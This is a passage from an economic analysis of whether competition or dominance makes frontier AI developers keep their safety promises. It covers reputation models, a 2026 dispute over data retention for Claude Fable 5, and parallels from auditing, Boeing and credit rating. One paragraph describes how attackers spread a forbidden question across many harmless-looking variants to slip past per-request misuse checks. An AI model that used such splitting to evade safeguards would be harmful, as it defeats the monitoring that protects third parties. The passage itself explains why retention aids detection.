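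Sales were also growing slowly by the standards of this market. In October, token spending by businesses that use Ramp rose 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI. A developer with slow sales growth has more reason to offer discounts to customers who commit, and those customers have more room to ask for something else instead, including better terms on safety.

### Moving part of the work

In the surveys that support the lock-in view, most executives said changing their main supplier would be difficult, and most of those who had tried to move between platforms had trouble. Ramp's data doesn't contradict these findings, because adding a supplier, sending it new work and removing an old system are very different tasks.

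Adding a supplier takes a contract, a security review and perhaps a few weeks of trials. This can be cheap, but it doesn't hurt the first supplier until the customer moves work to the new one. Businesses adopted Anthropic in very large numbers in the year to April, yet OpenAI's share was about the same at the end of that year as at the start.

A company can give new work to a rival more easily than it can move existing work, because for new work it has to write the prompts and build the tests whichever model it chooses. In the customer-service example from the first section, leaving costs $0.8 million a year, so a company that values the safety difference at $0.6 million a year stays. If the same company builds a second system of the same size, and values safety there just as much, it has nothing to rebuild. Choosing the safer rival then costs it only the $0.3 million a year it loses because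 the rival's model is slightly worse, so it chooses the rival for the new system.

Customers could seriously punish a developer over time by taking new work elsewhere, even if they never moved any existing work. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so more than 90% of it came from sales added since then. But some of those sales came from customers making heavier use of systems they had already built, which are harder to move, and the proportion of new work will shrink as growth slows.

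Removing an embedded system is the job that the surveys of lock-in mostly had in mind. Model routers are supposed to make it cheaper. A router is a piece of software that sits between a company's own programs and the models they use, and it works roughly like this:

1. The company's program sends every request to the router, in one standard format.
2. The router chooses a model by rules that the company has set, such as "use the cheapest model for short questions" or "use the second supplier if the first is down".
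3. It converts the request into the format that the chosen model needs, and converts the answer back.

With a router, an engineer can move 5% of the requests to a different developer by editing a rule, compare the results, and raise the share if they are good enough. Some routing services also put all the models on one bill. The company still has to adjust its prompts and check the new model's mistakes, so a router removes only part of the switching cost, probably the smaller part. It also does little for agents that run on one developer's own platform.

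Ramp tracks payments to platforms that offer hundreds of models in this way. In June, 5.8% of businesses that spend money on AI used one, up from 4.5% in January, and by August it was 6.4%. The median user of these platforms spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that buys AI. Companies that have built their own router wouldn't show up in these figures. A good deal of revenue may therefore come from companies that have the means to move their spending to another developer. But few have used a router to drop the big developers, since 96.4% of the businesses on these platforms still paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

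Companies can quickly move work between models from the same developer. Frontier models' share of tokens peaked at 53% in August and had fallen to 45% by Ramp's next update. Businesses told Ramp they were making cheaper models the default for all their staff. Saving money was enough reason to switch, but few buyers have shown that they would switch over a safety promise.

### Why companies switch

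In Menlo Ventures' 2024 survey, security and safety came first among the reasons companies gave for changing models, at 46%. But corporate buyers mostly use those words to mean keeping their company's data from leaking, and perhaps stopping the model from embarrassing it. The survey is therefore weak evidence that customers would punish a developer for breaking a safety promise, since a customer could switch over security without having read any developer's safety framework.

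More recent accounts are mainly about money, quality and data. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described companies realizing how much they were spending on Claude. Ramp said Anthropic's problems in spring included outages, worsening results and a model update that tripled the cost of any request containing an image. It also said customers had turned against OpenAI or Anthropic over "policy stances", product updates and billing changes. Policy stances are the closest of these to a moral reason, but Ramp doesn't say which stances it meant or how many customers left over them.

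Control over data became a bigger concern during the year. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported that some executives feared their company's know-how would end up with competitors, or that AI developers would use it to build rival products. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they don't train models on enterprise customers' data. Some companies were worried enough to look for ways to depend less on either of them.

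None of these accounts names a company that left a developer because the developer had broken a safety promise. Some may have done so unnoticed, since companies seldom announce why they dropped a supplier, and one that gave its next project to a rival would attract no attention. But reporters covered customers' complaints about price and privacy in some detail in 2026, and a large customer leaving over a weakened safety framework would have been newsworthy. For now, there is much better evidence that businesses can leave than that they would leave for this reason.

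### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The clearest recent case of business customers changing a developer's safety practice began in June 2026, and the customers were objecting to a safeguard. Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has extra protections against misuse in hacking and biology, so Anthropic could sell it more widely. From 9 June, Anthropic would keep all prompts sent to these models, and all their responses, for 30 days.

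Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explained why. Some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through, and each version may look harmless on its own. People running a spying campaign can spread their work even more thinly. To spot these patterns, Anthropic's automated systems have to examine many requests together, which they can't do if the company deletes each one immediately. Its staff could read a conversation only in limited cases, such as when the systems had flagged it.

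Many businesses had zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that the new rule overrode those agreements for the new models, with no way to opt out. So these customers had their own broken promise to complain about, though it was a privacy promise that Anthropic had broken for the sake of safety.

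An adviser who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the data retention requirement. Banks, hospitals and law firms in particular had trouble using the models. A bank that lets another company hold its clients' data may have to notify those clients and rewrite its contracts with them. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models.

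OpenAI then saw a chance to win customers. On 19 August it repeated that enterprises could use its frontier models with zero data retention, and previewed a way to monitor for misuse without holding their data. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let enterprises keep the data in their own cloud accounts (Popular AI, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*). The timing suggests that OpenAI's offer added to the pressure, but Anthropic must already have been working on its plan for some time.

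On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) set out the replacement, which the company had worked on with more than 100 customers. The data stays in storage that the customer controls, where Anthropic's automated systems scan it for signs of serious misuse. Warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the new system reached public beta in late November.

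This supports the view that business customers have power. In less than three months, they changed the safety arrangements for the most capable models Anthropic sold. They did this mostly by objecting rather than leaving, and the companies that objected were large. Anthropic's discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* called them a self-selected group of large buyers. A ten-person company that disliked the rule could mostly only wait for it to change.

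Few business customers seem to have left. The share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic rose slightly between June and August. Customers could decline the new Claude models and keep using older ones, which the retention requirement didn't cover. This involves almost no switching costs, and it hurts a developer that has spent heavily on a new model. Mowshowitz lists the requirement among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter compared with OpenAI, along with Claude models that people disliked and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Kharazian, whom Сизов quotes, blamed the disappointing uptake of Fable 5 on its price and the retention requirement. Nobody has separated the effects of the two.

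The effect on safety is harder to judge. The new design may keep most of what Anthropic wanted, since its systems can still look for patterns across a customer's requests, and Anthropic says that most of the companies it worked with understood the value of this. But Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic says effective detection needs stored data, so for close to three months at least, it served those customers without a safeguard it considered necessary. The new arrangement also depends on customers acting on the warnings. A bank will want to know that a criminal has stolen its passwords, but a company may ignore a warning if its own managers are behind the misuse.

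The customers behaved much as the inequality in the first section would predict. Most of the burden of retention fell on them, in legal work and risk to their clients' secrets, while much of the benefit went to strangers whom an attacker might otherwise have harmed. Other safeguards have the same problem whenever they slow a model down or make it refuse more requests, so some business customers might well be pleased if a developer quietly dropped one of those.

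## The view that a dominant developer has more to lose

People who hold the third view can accept that a dominant developer has power over its customers. They argue that this power also brings large future profits, which give the company more to lose if customers stop trusting it. A small developer in a crowded market earns little on each sale, so it may decide that protecting its reputation isn't worth the cost of a safeguard. If this view is right, more competition among AI developers could make safety promises less reliable.

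Economists have disagreed about this since the 1980s. Most of their models concern ordinary products whose quality buyers can't judge in advance. A business that relies on a developer's safety framework is in roughly the same position as those buyers.

### Why honest sellers need a premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a company will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. They assumed that buyers can't judge the product before paying for it but can easily punish cheating, because as soon as a company cheats one buyer, all the others hear about it and stop buying.

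Even so, the threat of losing every customer may not be enough. In a perfectly competitive market, the price just covers the cost of making a good product, so a company loses no profit when future sales disappear. Cheating is profitable, because the company can sell a poor product at the good product's price until customers find out. Customers who understand this won't pay for more than the lowest quality, so nobody makes the better product, even though people would have paid what it costs.

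Klein and Leffler answer that customers can keep a company honest by paying a price above cost. The premium gives the company a steady extra profit for as long as it stays honest, and it will stay honest if that stream of profit is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. They compare the premium to "protection money". They also point out that the idea goes back at least to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because people trusted them with precious metals.

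Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the premium has to be. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an earlier version, gives the formula as

price = *c* + *r* × (*c* − *c*₀)

where *c* is the cost of making the promised quality, *c*₀ is the cost of the lowest quality a company can legally sell, and *r* is the interest rate over the time customers take to discover what they have bought.

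Suppose a good product costs $10 to make, the worst legal one costs $6, and the interest rate is 10% per period. The price then has to be at least $10.40. An extra $0.40 in every future period is worth $4 today, which is what the company would save by cheating a customer once.

The premium has to be much larger if bad quality is hard to notice. If customers need five periods to discover it instead of one, the price in this example rises to about $12.44. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of noticing in any period, the price rises to $14, so the premium is 40% of cost instead of 4%. Shapiro gives a safety feature as an example of something customers may not detect even after buying. A skipped test or a weakened safeguard at an AI company is probably at least as hard to detect, so a developer would need a large profit margin for reputation alone to keep it honest.

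A legal minimum standard lowers the premium needed to keep a company honest, because it limits how much the company can save by cheating. If the worst legal product cost $8 to make instead of $6, the premium would fall from $0.40 to $0.20. California's law on frontier AI sets no such minimum, so it does little to reduce the premium.

Klein and Leffler, like Shapiro, assumed small sellers, whose prices stay above cost because customers are suspicious of low prices. A dominant company can usually keep its price above cost without that suspicion, and the third view depends on this difference.

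### How competition can remove the premium

If every seller charges $10.40 for a product that costs them $10, each would like more customers at that price and could try to attract them by charging less. In the earlier models this fails because customers assume that a seller who charges less will cheat. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, asked whether customers would be right to assume that.

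Suppose a company cuts its price to $10.10 for one period and then goes back to $10.40. Cheating would still save it $4 per customer, and staying honest would still preserve $0.40 per customer in every later period. Its promise is therefore as believable as it was at $10.40, and a sensible customer should accept the lower price. If the new customers stay, the company gains permanently by giving up a little money once. But every other company can do the same, so the price can't stay at $10.40, and without the premium no company has a reason to keep quality up.

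This happens only if the price cut wins customers who stay. A company that expects them to leave again profits most by cheating them while it has them, and customers who see this will ignore the discount. In Kranton's model, switching costs keep each company's sales steady, so it seldom has an unusually large number of customers to cheat, and a smaller premium is enough to keep it honest. Switching costs also make customers more likely to stay once a company has won them, which makes the price cut more attractive.

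Anthropic's discounts for customers who sign multi-year contracts look a lot like Kranton's price cut, since the company gives up money now to secure years of sales. Prices per token have also fallen quickly. Neither fact shows that the premium is disappearing, because the cost of running the models may have fallen just as fast.

*Reputation and Competition in a Hidden Action Model* (Fedele and Tedeschi, 2014) shows how the premium can survive competition. In its model, a company that undercuts its rivals loses customers, because buyers work out that it would gain by cheating at that price. This result seems to depend on buyers expecting the low price to last. It also requires them to treat a low price as a warning, and businesses' move to cheaper AI models in autumn 2026 gives little sign that they do.

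Kranton thought trade associations might solve the problem by limiting entry and punishing members who cut quality, as guilds once did. That would protect the premium by restricting competition, and Kranton noted that in the United States mostly only the government may regulate relations among companies.

### How competition can strengthen the threat to leave

Hörner (2002), in *Reputation and Competition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, starting from an argument about monopoly by the economist Bengt Holmström. Suppose a company with no rivals always makes an effort. Its results are usually good, but bad luck occasionally spoils one. After enough good results, customers become convinced the company is careful, so when something goes wrong they blame bad luck and keep paying as before. The company can then stop making an effort without losing anything, so customers can't rely on it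 to keep trying.

Rivals change this because customers also care whether the company is better than its competitors. In the case Hörner concentrates on, customers leave after a single bad result, since they can buy from companies that have never had one. Prices rise as a company's clean record gets longer, so a company with a long record has a higher price to lose. A company can't easily win customers by charging less than its rivals, because customers would expect it to stop making an effort at the lower price.

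Hirschman thought of exit mainly as something that helps a declining company recover. In Hörner's model, the possibility of exit stops the company from slacking in the first place. But luck also affects results, so even careful companies eventually lose their customers.

Customers in the model can also leave freely. A business that would have to rebuild its software to switch developers won't leave over one bad result, and the developer knows this. Hörner's result therefore favors competition only where customers can switch freely.

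Holmström's argument about monopoly may apply to a dominant AI developer with a long clean record. Customers who are already sure it is careful may see a missed safety test as an oversight, even though the same lapse would worry them at a company they knew less well. A good reputation can therefore protect a developer from the consequences of a breach, at least the first time.

### Why the number of rivals gives no simple answer

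*Imperfect competition and commitment* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) explains that the two effects Kranton and Hörner describe can operate at the same time. A company keeps its quality up if the short-term cost is no greater than the difference in value between starting the next period with a good reputation and starting it with a bad one. More competition usually lowers a trusted company's profits. It also lowers a distrusted company's profits, perhaps by more, and may reduce the sales on which a company could save money by cheating. Whether the company becomes more honest depends on which of these falls fastest.

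Bar-Isaac illustrates this with one company that can cheat and rivals that never do. In one example, the company keeps its promise if it has between 3 and 23 rivals. With fewer than 3, it would still sell nearly as much after customers had stopped trusting it. With more than 23, even a trusted company earns too little for its reputation to be worth protecting.

Nobody should take 3 as a target for the AI industry, because a small change in any of Bar-Isaac's figures would move the limits a long way. Putting those figures back into the formulas shows that the future loss from cheating never exceeds the immediate gain by more than about 5%. In another example, with the number of rivals fixed at five, the company goes from honest to dishonest, back to honest, and then to dishonest again as the products become more alike.

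Other models give mixed results. In Vanin's *Competition, Reputation and Cheating* (2009), competition reduces the reward for honesty, because honest companies earn less, but may increase the punishment for cheating, because customers have more alternatives. Vanin found that closer substitutes lower the average quality of new products, while the number of companies has no clear effect. Vanin also reports a model by the economists Dana and Fong in which reputation is easiest to maintain in a market with a few large companies, like that for frontier AI. In that model, however, the punishment for cheating comes from rival companies, not customers.

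Chen and Hua (2017) support the third view fairly directly for product safety. They found that a company gains less from keeping its reputation when products are more alike or when it has more competitors. *Markets Torts and Social Inefficiency* (2005), by contrast, found that when products are close substitutes, companies spend more than would be best for society on safety measures whose cost doesn't depend on how much they sell, because a safer product takes customers away from rivals. When products are poor substitutes, companies spend too little on these measures. Testing an AI model before release is such a measure, since the developer pays for it once however many people use the model. But more testing can win customers only if they can tell that the developer has done it.

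### A condition for keeping a safety promise

With a few simplifications, one can calculate Bar-Isaac's inequality. Suppose a developer earns a profit of *π* each year and can save a one-off amount by breaking a safety promise. Customers find out with probability *p*. (In the buyer's inequality in the first section, *p* was the yearly loss of performance.) If they find out, the developer loses a share *l* of its profit in every later year; otherwise it loses nothing.

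The expected loss next year is *p* × *l* × *π*. A developer cares less about next year's money than this year's, so it multiplies that loss by *δ*, a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies the loss in the year after by *δ*², the next by *δ*³, and so on. These weights add up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so the developer keeps its promise if

saving from breach ≤ *p* × *l* × *π* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

With *δ* = 0.9, the last term is 9, which means that a permanent loss counts as much as nine years of that loss taken at once. Here are three invented developers, each with an even chance of detection (*p* = 0.5):

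| Developer | Yearly profit *π* | Share lost *l* | Expected loss from breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 10 | 0.6 | 27 |
| Dominant, customers locked in | 40 | 0.1 | 18 |
| Dominant, customers can leave | 40 | 0.4 | 72 |

If breaking its safety promise would save a developer 20, the competitive developer and the dominant developer whose customers can leave both keep the promise. Only the dominant developer with locked-in customers does better by breaking it.

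In this example, dominance makes a breach much easier to deter unless customers find it very hard to switch. To deter a breach that saves 20, customers must be able to take away about 11% of the dominant developer's profit, compared with about 44% of the competitive developer's.

But the example assumes that every developer saves the same amount by breaking its promise, which is often wrong. Monitoring conversations for misuse takes computing power, so a developer with four times the business would probably save about four times as much by dropping it. The dominant developer whose customers can leave would then save 80 and risk only 72, so it would break the promise. The competitive developer would still save 20 and risk 27, so it would keep the promise. Large profits are therefore a better guarantee of promises with a fixed cost, such as testing each new model, than of promises whose cost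 grows with use.

Competition can also affect how much a developer gains by breaking a safety promise. Skipping a month of tests is worth more if a rival is about to release a better model. Anthropic defended dropping its promise to pause by pointing to less careful rivals. A developer with a long lead would have less reason to make that argument and less to gain by hurrying.

The chance of detection may also depend on a company's size. Fedele and Tedeschi assume that news about large companies travels faster, partly because more analysts follow them, which makes large companies' promises more credible in their model. They admit that the opposite may sometimes be true. One possible reason, based on Burnat and Davidson's argument about lock-in, is that customers who can't leave have less reason to monitor their supplier. If the chance of detection fell below about 14%, even the dominant developer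 whose customers can leave would gain from a breach that saves 20.

A developer in a hurry may give the future much less weight. With *δ* = 0.5, the last term in the condition falls from 9 to 1, and the 72 becomes 8. Klein and Leffler describe the extreme case, in which customers know the date of a company's last sale. No premium is then enough to prevent cheating. The company will cheat in the last period because it has no later sales to lose. Customers will expect this and refuse to pay a premium in that period, so the company will cheat in the period before as well, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the date can prevent this. An AI developer seldom expects to close on a known date, but one that believes the next two years will decide who controls the industry may think about its reputation in much the same way.

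### Safety that customers pay for

A developer can also profit from safety without any threat to its reputation. If a safer model saves its customers money, it can charge them more. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled this in October for a single AI provider that sells to several competing businesses. One example is a group of travel agencies that use the provider's model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. The model has four steps:

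1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which makes the model safer for every agency.
2. Each agency negotiates its own fee with the provider.
3. Each agency can pay for more safety training for its own chatbot.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

The provider may spend too little in the first step, because it bears the whole cost of its safety training but collects only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose the training costs $60 million and would save ten agencies $10 million each. If the provider can collect only half of that saving, it would lose $10 million on the training and so doesn't do it, although the provider and agencies together would have been $40 million better off. The agencies would be willing to cover the $10 million jointly, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for the others.

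Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each generally spends more on safety than would maximize the group's profits. But competition also reduces their profits, and Tsoy finds that it can lower total spending on safety.

A provider also invests more if customers pay a flat subscription than if they pay for each token. Anthropic mostly charges by use, so by this argument it has less incentive to invest than it would if it mostly charged flat subscriptions.

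Tsoy also considers a market with several providers. As long as switching between them is somewhat difficult, competition lowers the fees they can charge but doesn't change how much they invest in safety. This result counts against both the view that competition improves safety and the view that a dominant provider is more careful.

The model covers everyday errors such as toxic replies and bad advice, not catastrophes. It also assumes that the provider suffers no damage to its own reputation, and that customers know how much it has spent on safety when they negotiate. The provider can't promise one level of safety and then deliver another, so the model doesn't test whether reputation makes developers keep their promises. But it shows that a provider can have a reason to invest in safety before anyone threatens to leave, and that this reason may be too weak.

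### Whether developers have profits to protect

Frontier developers have enormous sales, but a company that makes no profit on its customers loses nothing when they leave. The third view holds only if a developer earns more from a customer than it would save by no longer serving that customer.

A dominant developer can have more to lose even if it reports little or no profit. Klein and Leffler measured the premium as the price above the costs a company can recover if it stops selling, so they left out sunk costs, which the company has already paid or must pay regardless. They compared sunk costs to collateral that the company forfeits if it cheats, and gave long contracts with suppliers as an example. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power fit this description quite well.

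In a hypothetical example, a developer has sales of 100, owes 70 for computing regardless of use, and spends another 20 that varies with use, leaving a profit of 10. If a tenth of its customers leave, its sales fall to 90 and its variable costs to 18, but it still owes the 70, so its profit falls by 80%, to 2. The *l* in the developer's condition can therefore be much larger than the share of customers who leave, at least until the computing contracts end. The difference is smaller when computing power is scarce, because the developer can then sell its spare capacity.

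Growth also gives developers more to protect. Klein and Leffler observed that a company with growing demand needs a smaller premium to stay honest, because it has more future sales to lose. If profit grew by 5% a year forever, the 9 in the developer's condition would become about 17. The growth rates of 2026 are unlikely to last, but even much slower growth would make a developer's future profits matter much more than its current ones.

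Most frontier developers therefore probably have something substantial to protect. Whether the leader has more to protect than its rivals is less certain. It has more customers, but if it won them with deep discounts, it may earn less on each.

### Whether the buyer bears the harm

Klein and Leffler use the taste of a hamburger as an example of a quality that courts would struggle to measure. A customer who buys a bad hamburger finds out quickly and has a personal reason not to come back. Many of the promises in a safety framework are harder for customers to check and mainly protect other people. If a developer weakens a safeguard against helping people make biological weapons, a bank that uses its model to summarise loan applications will notice no change, and any harm will mostly fall on strangers.

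For a breach like this, *l* could be tiny even if customers could leave immediately. A dominant developer that lost only 2% of its yearly profit of 40 would risk 3.6, far less than the 20 it saves. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 suggested that dropping a safeguard might even please some customers.

Customers might still take the breach as a sign that the developer is unreliable. A company that quietly breaks its promise about dangerous capabilities may also break its promise not to train on customers' data, and a careful buyer could leave for that reason without thinking much about weapons. This is plausible, and on the third view, reputation can protect the public as well as customers only if it is true. But the reasons businesses gave for changing suppliers in 2026 show little sign of it so far.

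Large profits could also make a developer more careful about accidents, whatever its customers think of its promises. With *δ* = 0.9, a developer that expects to earn 40 a year has future profits worth 360. If skipping a safeguard adds a 1% chance of an accident that would close the company, its expected loss is 3.6, compared with 0.9 for a developer that expects to earn 10 a year. Both losses are small because a company can't lose more than it has, so an accident that did ten times as much damage to other people would cost the developer no more.

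The case for the third view is therefore stronger for promises about security, privacy and reliability, where a breach hurts paying customers, than for promises about catastrophic risks, the main subject of safety frameworks.

### Where the three views part

People on all sides could accept the developer's condition. They disagree about the numbers that belong in it, and these depend on questions of fact:

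1. **How much profit does a dominant company lose after a breach?** Those who believe in lock-in expect a small loss, and those who think customers can leave expect a large one. The third view needs only a moderate share, about 11% in the example above, because the profit is so large. The records of other concentrated industries can help here.
2. **Does a safer rival exist?** Customers in Hörner's model can always go to a company with a better record. If every frontier developer is equally careless, easy switching won't help.
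3. **Can the largest partners and buyers act?** A few customers provide most of the revenue, and cloud partners and governments may have more power over a developer than thousands of small businesses, or may depend on it too much to use that power.
4. **Does the saving from a breach grow with the developer's size?** If it does, a dominant developer has more to gain from a breach as well as more to lose.
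5. **Do customers punish a breach that mainly endangers other people?** If they don't, a developer has little to fear from them over its most important promises, however large its profits are and however easily they could leave.

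## What other concentrated industries show

Auditing, aircraft making and credit rating can help show how much a dominant company loses after a breach. Each industry has a few large suppliers, and its buyers struggle to judge quality before something goes wrong. None of them matches frontier AI exactly. Each case also begins with a company that misbehaved, so we can't learn from these cases how many others behaved well because they feared losing customers.

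### Auditors whose clients left late

An auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors can trust them. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and switching is expensive because a new auditor has to learn the business.

The best-known case is Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest auditors until its client Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) cites a finding that 95% of client departures came after prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002. By then the firm looked likely to close, and its clients would have needed a new auditor whether or not they cared about audit quality. Andersen had also been losing clients more slowly since 2000, before the problems at Enron came to light.

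Skinner and Srinivasan found a cleaner test in Japan, where investors almost never sued auditors. (In the United States, a client may leave a disgraced auditor because lawsuits are draining the money that investors could claim if another audit failed.) They studied ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of the accounting network PwC:

1. In 2004, the cosmetics company Kanebo revealed a fraud that had overstated its income by about $1.9 billion over five years. ChuoAoyama had audited the accounts.
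2. In 2005, prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices and indicted three of its auditors, and its board resigned.
3. In May 2006, the Japanese financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama for two months, starting in July. PwC moved some clients to a new firm, Aarata, which it presented as the better one, and renamed the rest Misuzu.
4. In December 2006, a scandal emerged at another client, and two months later PwC announced that Misuzu would close.

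ChuoAoyama had 471 listed clients in the year before the arrests and 469 in the year of the arrests. After the suspension, it and the two successor firms had 362 between them, a loss of about 23%. The other large auditors usually lost around 1% of their clients in a year.

These departures look like a response to poor quality. Larger companies and those with more room to grow, which probably need investors' trust the most, were more likely to leave. Those that left in 2006 didn't simply follow their old audit partners to new firms. They also don't seem to have left because they expected the firm to fail, since no company left between the end of the suspension and the December scandal.

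Besides publicising the problem, the suspension made many clients look for a temporary replacement, because Japanese companies must have an auditor at all times. Those clients bore part of the switching cost even if they later returned. Murase, Numata and Takeda found, in *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors*, that former ChuoAoyama clients with more concern for their reputation tended to leave Misuzu. According to Skinner and Srinivasan, the same researchers also found that clients with high switching costs tended to stay. The firm had lost two clients because of a year of arrests and headlines, and it lost more than a hundred because of the two-month suspension.

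This somewhat supports the view that a dominant company has a lot to lose. In the previous section's invented example, customers had to take away about 11% of a dominant developer's profit to deter a breach, and ChuoAoyama lost about twice that share of its clients. Results in other countries were mixed. Skinner and Srinivasan cite one study in which British clients generally kept their auditors after failed audits, and another in which unusually many German clients dropped KPMG after a scandal.

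The Japanese clients that left hardly ever said why. In a random sample of 40 companies, every one either gave no reason or used standard wording about the suspension. The lack of AI customers who publicly blame a broken safety promise may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that customers don't leave over one.

### Why prosecutors may have spared KPMG

Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large auditors. In August 2005, one of them, KPMG, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. The US Justice Department agreed to put off prosecution, and eventually drop it, if KPMG paid $456 million and accepted outside monitoring.

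A common explanation is that prosecutors feared an indictment would destroy KPMG as it had destroyed Andersen, leaving three firms to audit nearly every large company. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said at the time that convicting a company can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. His remark fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because KPMG had also admitted guilt and cooperated, which would have counted in its favour anyway.

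If the explanation is right, concentration protects a company from its customers as well as from the law. Clients in both Japan and the United States left mainly after officials acted. A government that is afraid to act, as one might be with an AI developer it relies on, never gives customers that signal.

### Boeing's unhappy customers and Airbus's waiting list

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the American ban lasted 20 months. Airbus was the only realistic alternative for an airline that wanted a similar plane.

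Boeing's shares fell by about 11% in the two trading days after the second crash, which took more than $25 billion off its market value. In January 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at $18.6 billion, including $8.3 billion to compensate airlines. The criminal fine it agreed to a year later was $243.6 million, a little over 1% of that estimate. But most of the estimated cost still came from a decision by regulators, who had stopped Boeing from delivering planes.

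The airlines' behaviour is harder to interpret. Boeing's published figures for 2019 show 87 more orders removed than added, while Airbus gained 768. The Saudi airline Flyadeal dropped its plan to buy the MAX and chose Airbus. But few airlines would order a plane that nobody was allowed to fly, so much of Boeing's shortfall probably came from airlines waiting for the grounding to end. In June 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020, weeks after American regulators cleared the plane. Customers did cancel more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, but the pandemic had emptied their flights, and long delivery delays let many cancel without a penalty.

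An airline that wanted to switch to Airbus would also have had a long wait. At the end of 2019, Airbus had 7,482 planes on order and had delivered 863 that year, so clearing the backlog at that pace would have taken almost nine years. Southwest, which flies only 737s, would have had to retrain pilots and mechanics and stock a second set of parts. It ordered 100 more MAX jets in March 2021. Airlines mostly stayed with Boeing and bargained, and Boeing paid them a great deal of money.

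Boeing's case is a fairly close parallel in the number of suppliers and the cost of switching. But airlines had a much stronger motive to punish Boeing than most AI customers would have if a developer weakened a safeguard, because the airlines' own passengers and crews had died. Capacity also differs, since an AI developer can take on customers as fast as it can find computing power. That may take months when capacity is short, but it shouldn't take nine years.

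### Rating agencies after the financial crisis

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the grades, but the companies that issue the bonds usually choose and pay the agency. Before 2008, the three big agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, gave top grades to risky mortgage bonds. Ratings of structured finance, the category that includes mortgage bonds, brought in 53% of Moody's revenue in early 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*. Carrier Management (2013) reports that the official inquiry into the financial crisis blamed the three agencies for helping cause the recession.

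The three credit rating agencies kept most of the market despite their unusually public failure. They held 98.8% of all outstanding ratings in 2007, 96.5% at the end of 2012 and 94.15% at the end of 2023, the last figure according to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2025). Their share fell by less than five percentage points in 16 years.

The change is larger than that total suggests, because more than three quarters of outstanding ratings are on government bonds, where the three have almost no competition. Taking those out of the SEC's counts leaves 489,875 ratings, of which the big three had issued 384,850, or about 79%. Their share was only 67% for asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, though part of the rivals' share there comes from one smaller agency, DBRS, reclassifying its ratings. So competitors have won real business in an area close to where the big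 agencies failed, but it took them many years.

Investors have stayed with the big three rating agencies partly because of rules and habit. The SEC began writing ratings into its rules in 1975. Open Banker, a newsletter, reports that CalPERS, the largest public pension fund in the United States, still accepts only the big three in several of its investment programs. The three had also failed together, so an investor who distrusted S&P had little reason to prefer Moody's. In the buyer's inequality from the first section, the safety difference *v* between them was close to zero.

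The market for AI models looks even more concentrated than the market for credit ratings. The *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, gives a concentration index of 2,843 for ratings. The index for enterprise spending on AI models is at least 4,067, based on Menlo Ventures' figures.

### When a new rival made ratings worse

For decades S&P and Moody's had most of the credit rating business to themselves, until Fitch grew into a serious third competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's growth to test whether competition improves the quality of ratings. Competition seemed to make them worse. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched the bonds' market yields less closely and predicted default less accurately.

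The effect of Fitch's growth on credit ratings is still in dispute. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were going to change anyway. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the corporate bond market, controlling for hidden differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. For government borrowers, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did.

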